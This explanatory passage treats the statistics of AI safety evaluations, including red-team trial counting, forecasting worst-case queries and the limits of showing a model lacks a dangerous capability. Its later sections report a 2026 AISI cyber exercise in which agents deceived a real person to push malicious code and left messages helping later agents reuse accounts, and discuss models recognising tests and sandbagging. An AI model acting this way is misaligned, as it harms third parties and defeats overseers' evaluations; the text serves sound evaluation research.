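A larger benchmark would still not have the right profile. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real queries. The low similarity to real queries is unsurprising, since the benchmark writers meant their prompts to resemble attacks. It is unknown whether the prompts resemble real attacks because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists. She would rather see researchers build such a collection than enlarge the benchmarks.

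Kaur advises developers to stop relying on clean results for the rarest harms. Suppose developers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and want to know whether a model has an elevated harm rate or half that rate. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. A developer in that position should say so and name the other evidence it relies on. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open whether the other evidence is any stronger.

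### From "did not" to "cannot"

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is the "unsafe" one, that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at a rate of p0 or more. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

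Suppose a model tries 20 times to break into a practice network and fails every time. The 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 14 percent. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 50 would fail all 20 attempts about 67 percent of the time, yet an attacker who ran it 100 times would have an 87 percent chance of getting in at least once. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 50 with 95 percent confidence would take 149 attempts, all of them failures.

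Even 149 failures show only that the model rarely succeeds with the prompts, tools and time that these testers gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have seen the best a model can do. Further training or better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) may improve its performance. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) accordingly treats the highest level of danger found as an estimate of a lower bound. Its statistical model is meant to show how biased that estimate is, how often testers will miss a system that has crossed a threshold, and how late they will notice.

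The argument against upper bounds is right about close calls but too strong as a general rule. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper asks developers to demonstrate a large margin of safety because later scaffolding can add capability. A model that cannot do the easy parts of a task is probably far from doing all of it, whereas one that fails only at the last step may just need a better tool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar view in a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The template requires an explanation of why the evaluation was sufficient, such as evidence of precautions against too little effort by the testers and against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). AISI considers such an argument good for low-capability systems but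 would have less confidence in it as results approach the threshold.

Testers can make up for some of the difference in effort between themselves and an attacker. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it naive for Google DeepMind to conclude from its own testers' failure to cause harm that outsiders cannot, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. The company therefore plans to give its testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser ones. If the testers still fail, that is better evidence than a failure under an attacker's normal conditions, but deciding how many months of an attacker's work such an advantage replaces takes judgement.

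Tests can also overstate a capability. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that a model may solve a security exercise from memory if the solution was in its training data. They want experts to agree before the test on what level of capability counts as dangerous, because disputes are far more damaging once the results are in. Agreeing beforehand matters most when the results are close to that level, because a developer then has the strongest reason to argue that it was too strict.

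Some dangers depend on how much a model helps a person. An uplift study measures this by having some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. Suppose 10 of 50 participants succeed in each group. The observed difference is zero, but the 95 percent upper bound on the true difference is about 13 percentage points, so the study cannot rule out that the model raises the success rate from 20 to 30 percent. For such cases, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests, which regulators require for generic drugs, and at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

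*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also advises lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. This advice is cautious if the null hypothesis is that the model gives no help, since a stricter correction makes it harder to raise an alarm. If the null is that the model gives dangerous help, a stricter correction makes it harder to declare the model harmless, so leniency would protect the developer rather than the public.

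### What a failed attack proves

As explained earlier, the evidence from a failed attack depends on how far q1, the chance of drawing out harm from an unsafe model, exceeds q0, the same chance for an acceptable one. In Kaur's formula, one failed trial supplies

|log2((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))| bits,

which is zero if both chances are 0.9, however impressive a 90 percent success rate may look in a report.

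Evaluators must also count trials correctly. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, the whole campaign is one trial, so n is 1. A second trial must start again with a different expert or a fresh random seed, and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her formula in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

Uncertainty about q1 weakens the evidence considerably. In the earlier example, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, one failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence. If the evaluators estimated q1 by trying the procedure on ten models known to be unsafe, and it succeeded against nine, the 95 percent lower bound on q1 is about 0.61. At that value the failed campaign gives only 1.2 bits, and the odds in favour of the acceptable model rise by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9. Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires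 models that everyone accepts as safe, but an upper bound on q0 is enough for a cautious calculation.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same distribution as in real use.
2. Measure each elicitation probability q. For a specific harmful text, the model's own word probabilities give it directly. Otherwise the tester samples many answers and counts.
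3. Convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there gives the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For the Gumbel shape, the relation in step 4 is approximately linear.

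In practical terms, if the highest elicitation probability is 10^(−z), every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies z by the same factor. Suppose z is 6 for the top query in 100 and 4 for the top query in 1,000. The factor is two thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

| Queries | z | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
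| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have turned up no harmful answers. From the measured probabilities, however, the tester can predict that a million queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

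To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out instructions for making it. They measured the probabilities for Claude models from 2024, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The extreme-value forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, while a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, so some of the rest must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low create false confidence, and the extreme-value method made them in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

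Other forecasts did better. The team predicted what share of queries would exceed a set elicitation probability, although almost none in the sample had done so. The average error was a factor of six or seven, compared with factors in the thousands for the log-normal method. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from one model and checked them for useful instructions. The error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5, and the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether that query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

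They also tested the method on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The model chose between two answers to a question under varying system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model. When no system prompt in the sample made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the method's forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. The improvement is modest, and multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended work.

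The forecasts depend on the sample containing milder versions of the dangerous queries. Suppose the model does harm only when a certain phrase appears, the phrase always triggers the harm, and it occurs in 1 query in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of not containing it. If the phrase is missing, the scores show no trend towards harm, as with the detector that failed only on people in rain capes, and the forecast is far too low.

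Jones and colleagues list further limits. The line is fitted to ten points and has no error bars, so a developer cannot use it to reject the "unsafe" null at a stated confidence level. Their largest comparison extended the sample about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends it a millionfold. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false when attackers adapt to the model's answers. They suggest monitoring the model after release by updating the forecast with real queries, which could reduce the last two problems.

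### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent deceived a real person while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

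The overall rate was 10/122, or 8.2 percent. Treating the runs as independent, the exact binomial method gives these 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |

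The pooled rate of 8.2 percent does not describe any particular model, because it depends on how many runs each model received. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 25 or 26 would have shown the behaviour at that model's observed rate. The 19 separate actions AISI reported should not be used to calculate a binomial interval, because most belonged to one sustained line of activity.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used them. If the 43 runs of Mythos 5 carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 6 to 44 percent. Outsiders cannot tell from the counts how large the correction should be.

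A wider interval would still apply only to this exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent within the intended limits. That error does not explain every case, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. But the 122 runs were all attempts at one hard task under permissive conditions, whereas ordinary use mostly involves other tasks with the filters on. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

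Later experiments show how much the rate depends on the starting point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic repeatedly replayed one run from a particular moment. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The 83 percent rate is consistent with Mythos 5's 21 percent rate for the whole exercise, because the replays started when an attack was already close.

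A different denominator moves the rate much further in the other direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set that contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, which is about 25 million times lower than Mythos 5's rate in AISI's exercise. The comparison means very little, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The count also depends on how well the filter and the reviewing model detect incidents, and on whether the search covered all the relevant transcripts,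 which the first one did not.

The incident is much stronger evidence about what can happen than about how often it happens. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. One run was enough to refute the assumption that they would never do these things unprompted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer provides internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests. AISI could justify that change without knowing whether the true rate was 10 or 36 percent.

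### Models that recognise a test

A pedestrian detector cannot tell a test track from a road and behave better on the track. A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, and its answers may then differ from those it would give in use. Suppose it recognises a share a of test prompts. If it does harm at rate p_r when it recognises a test and at rate p_u when it does not, the test measures

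p(test) = a · p_r + (1 − a) · p_u.

If the model never mistakes real requests for tests, its rate of harm in use is p_u, the rate on prompts it does not recognise as tests. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the model recognises 90 percent of the test prompts. If it never does harm on those and does harm on 5 of every 1,000 others, the test measures a rate of 0.0005, half the limit, while the rate in use is 0.005, five times the limit.

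More trials make this worse, because they reduce random error around 0.0005, which is the wrong number, and so increase confidence in it. With 2,995 prompts and no harmful answer allowed, the model has a 22 percent chance of passing. The chance rises to 82 percent under the larger plan, which allows 12 failures in about 19,440 trials, and it approaches certainty with still larger tests of the same kind.

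If the testers knew a, they could correct for it by replacing p0 with (1 − a) · p0, as they would for reviewers who overlook failures. At a = 0.9, a clean test would need about 30,000 prompts instead of 2,995, and if the model recognised every test, no number of prompts would be enough. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so any estimate of a based on its stated reasoning may be too low.

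Kaur describes an extreme case in which the model decides once how to behave under test and all its answers follow from that decision. Thousands of prompts then provide no more information than the decision itself. Planting flaws in a reference model does not fully solve this problem, because evaluators who measure q1 on a model that does not hide its flaw will overestimate how often the same procedure would expose a model that does.

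The bias can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people. AISI (2026) returned to its incident in October to examine how alignment failures had contributed. Kumari reports that the institute found Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning to justify continuing. But the model also continued after being told repeatedly that the targets were real people unrelated to the test, and it often acknowledged that it might harm them. Telling a model that a situation is real does not guarantee that it treats the situation as real, so this experiment makes it less likely, but does not rule out, that the model continued because it believed the targets were simulated.

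Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. If a clean result is equally likely under both explanations, further clean runs cannot help decide between them. To separate the explanations, evaluators would have to change the signs that give a test away and see whether the behaviour changes too, or compare the tests with records of real use.
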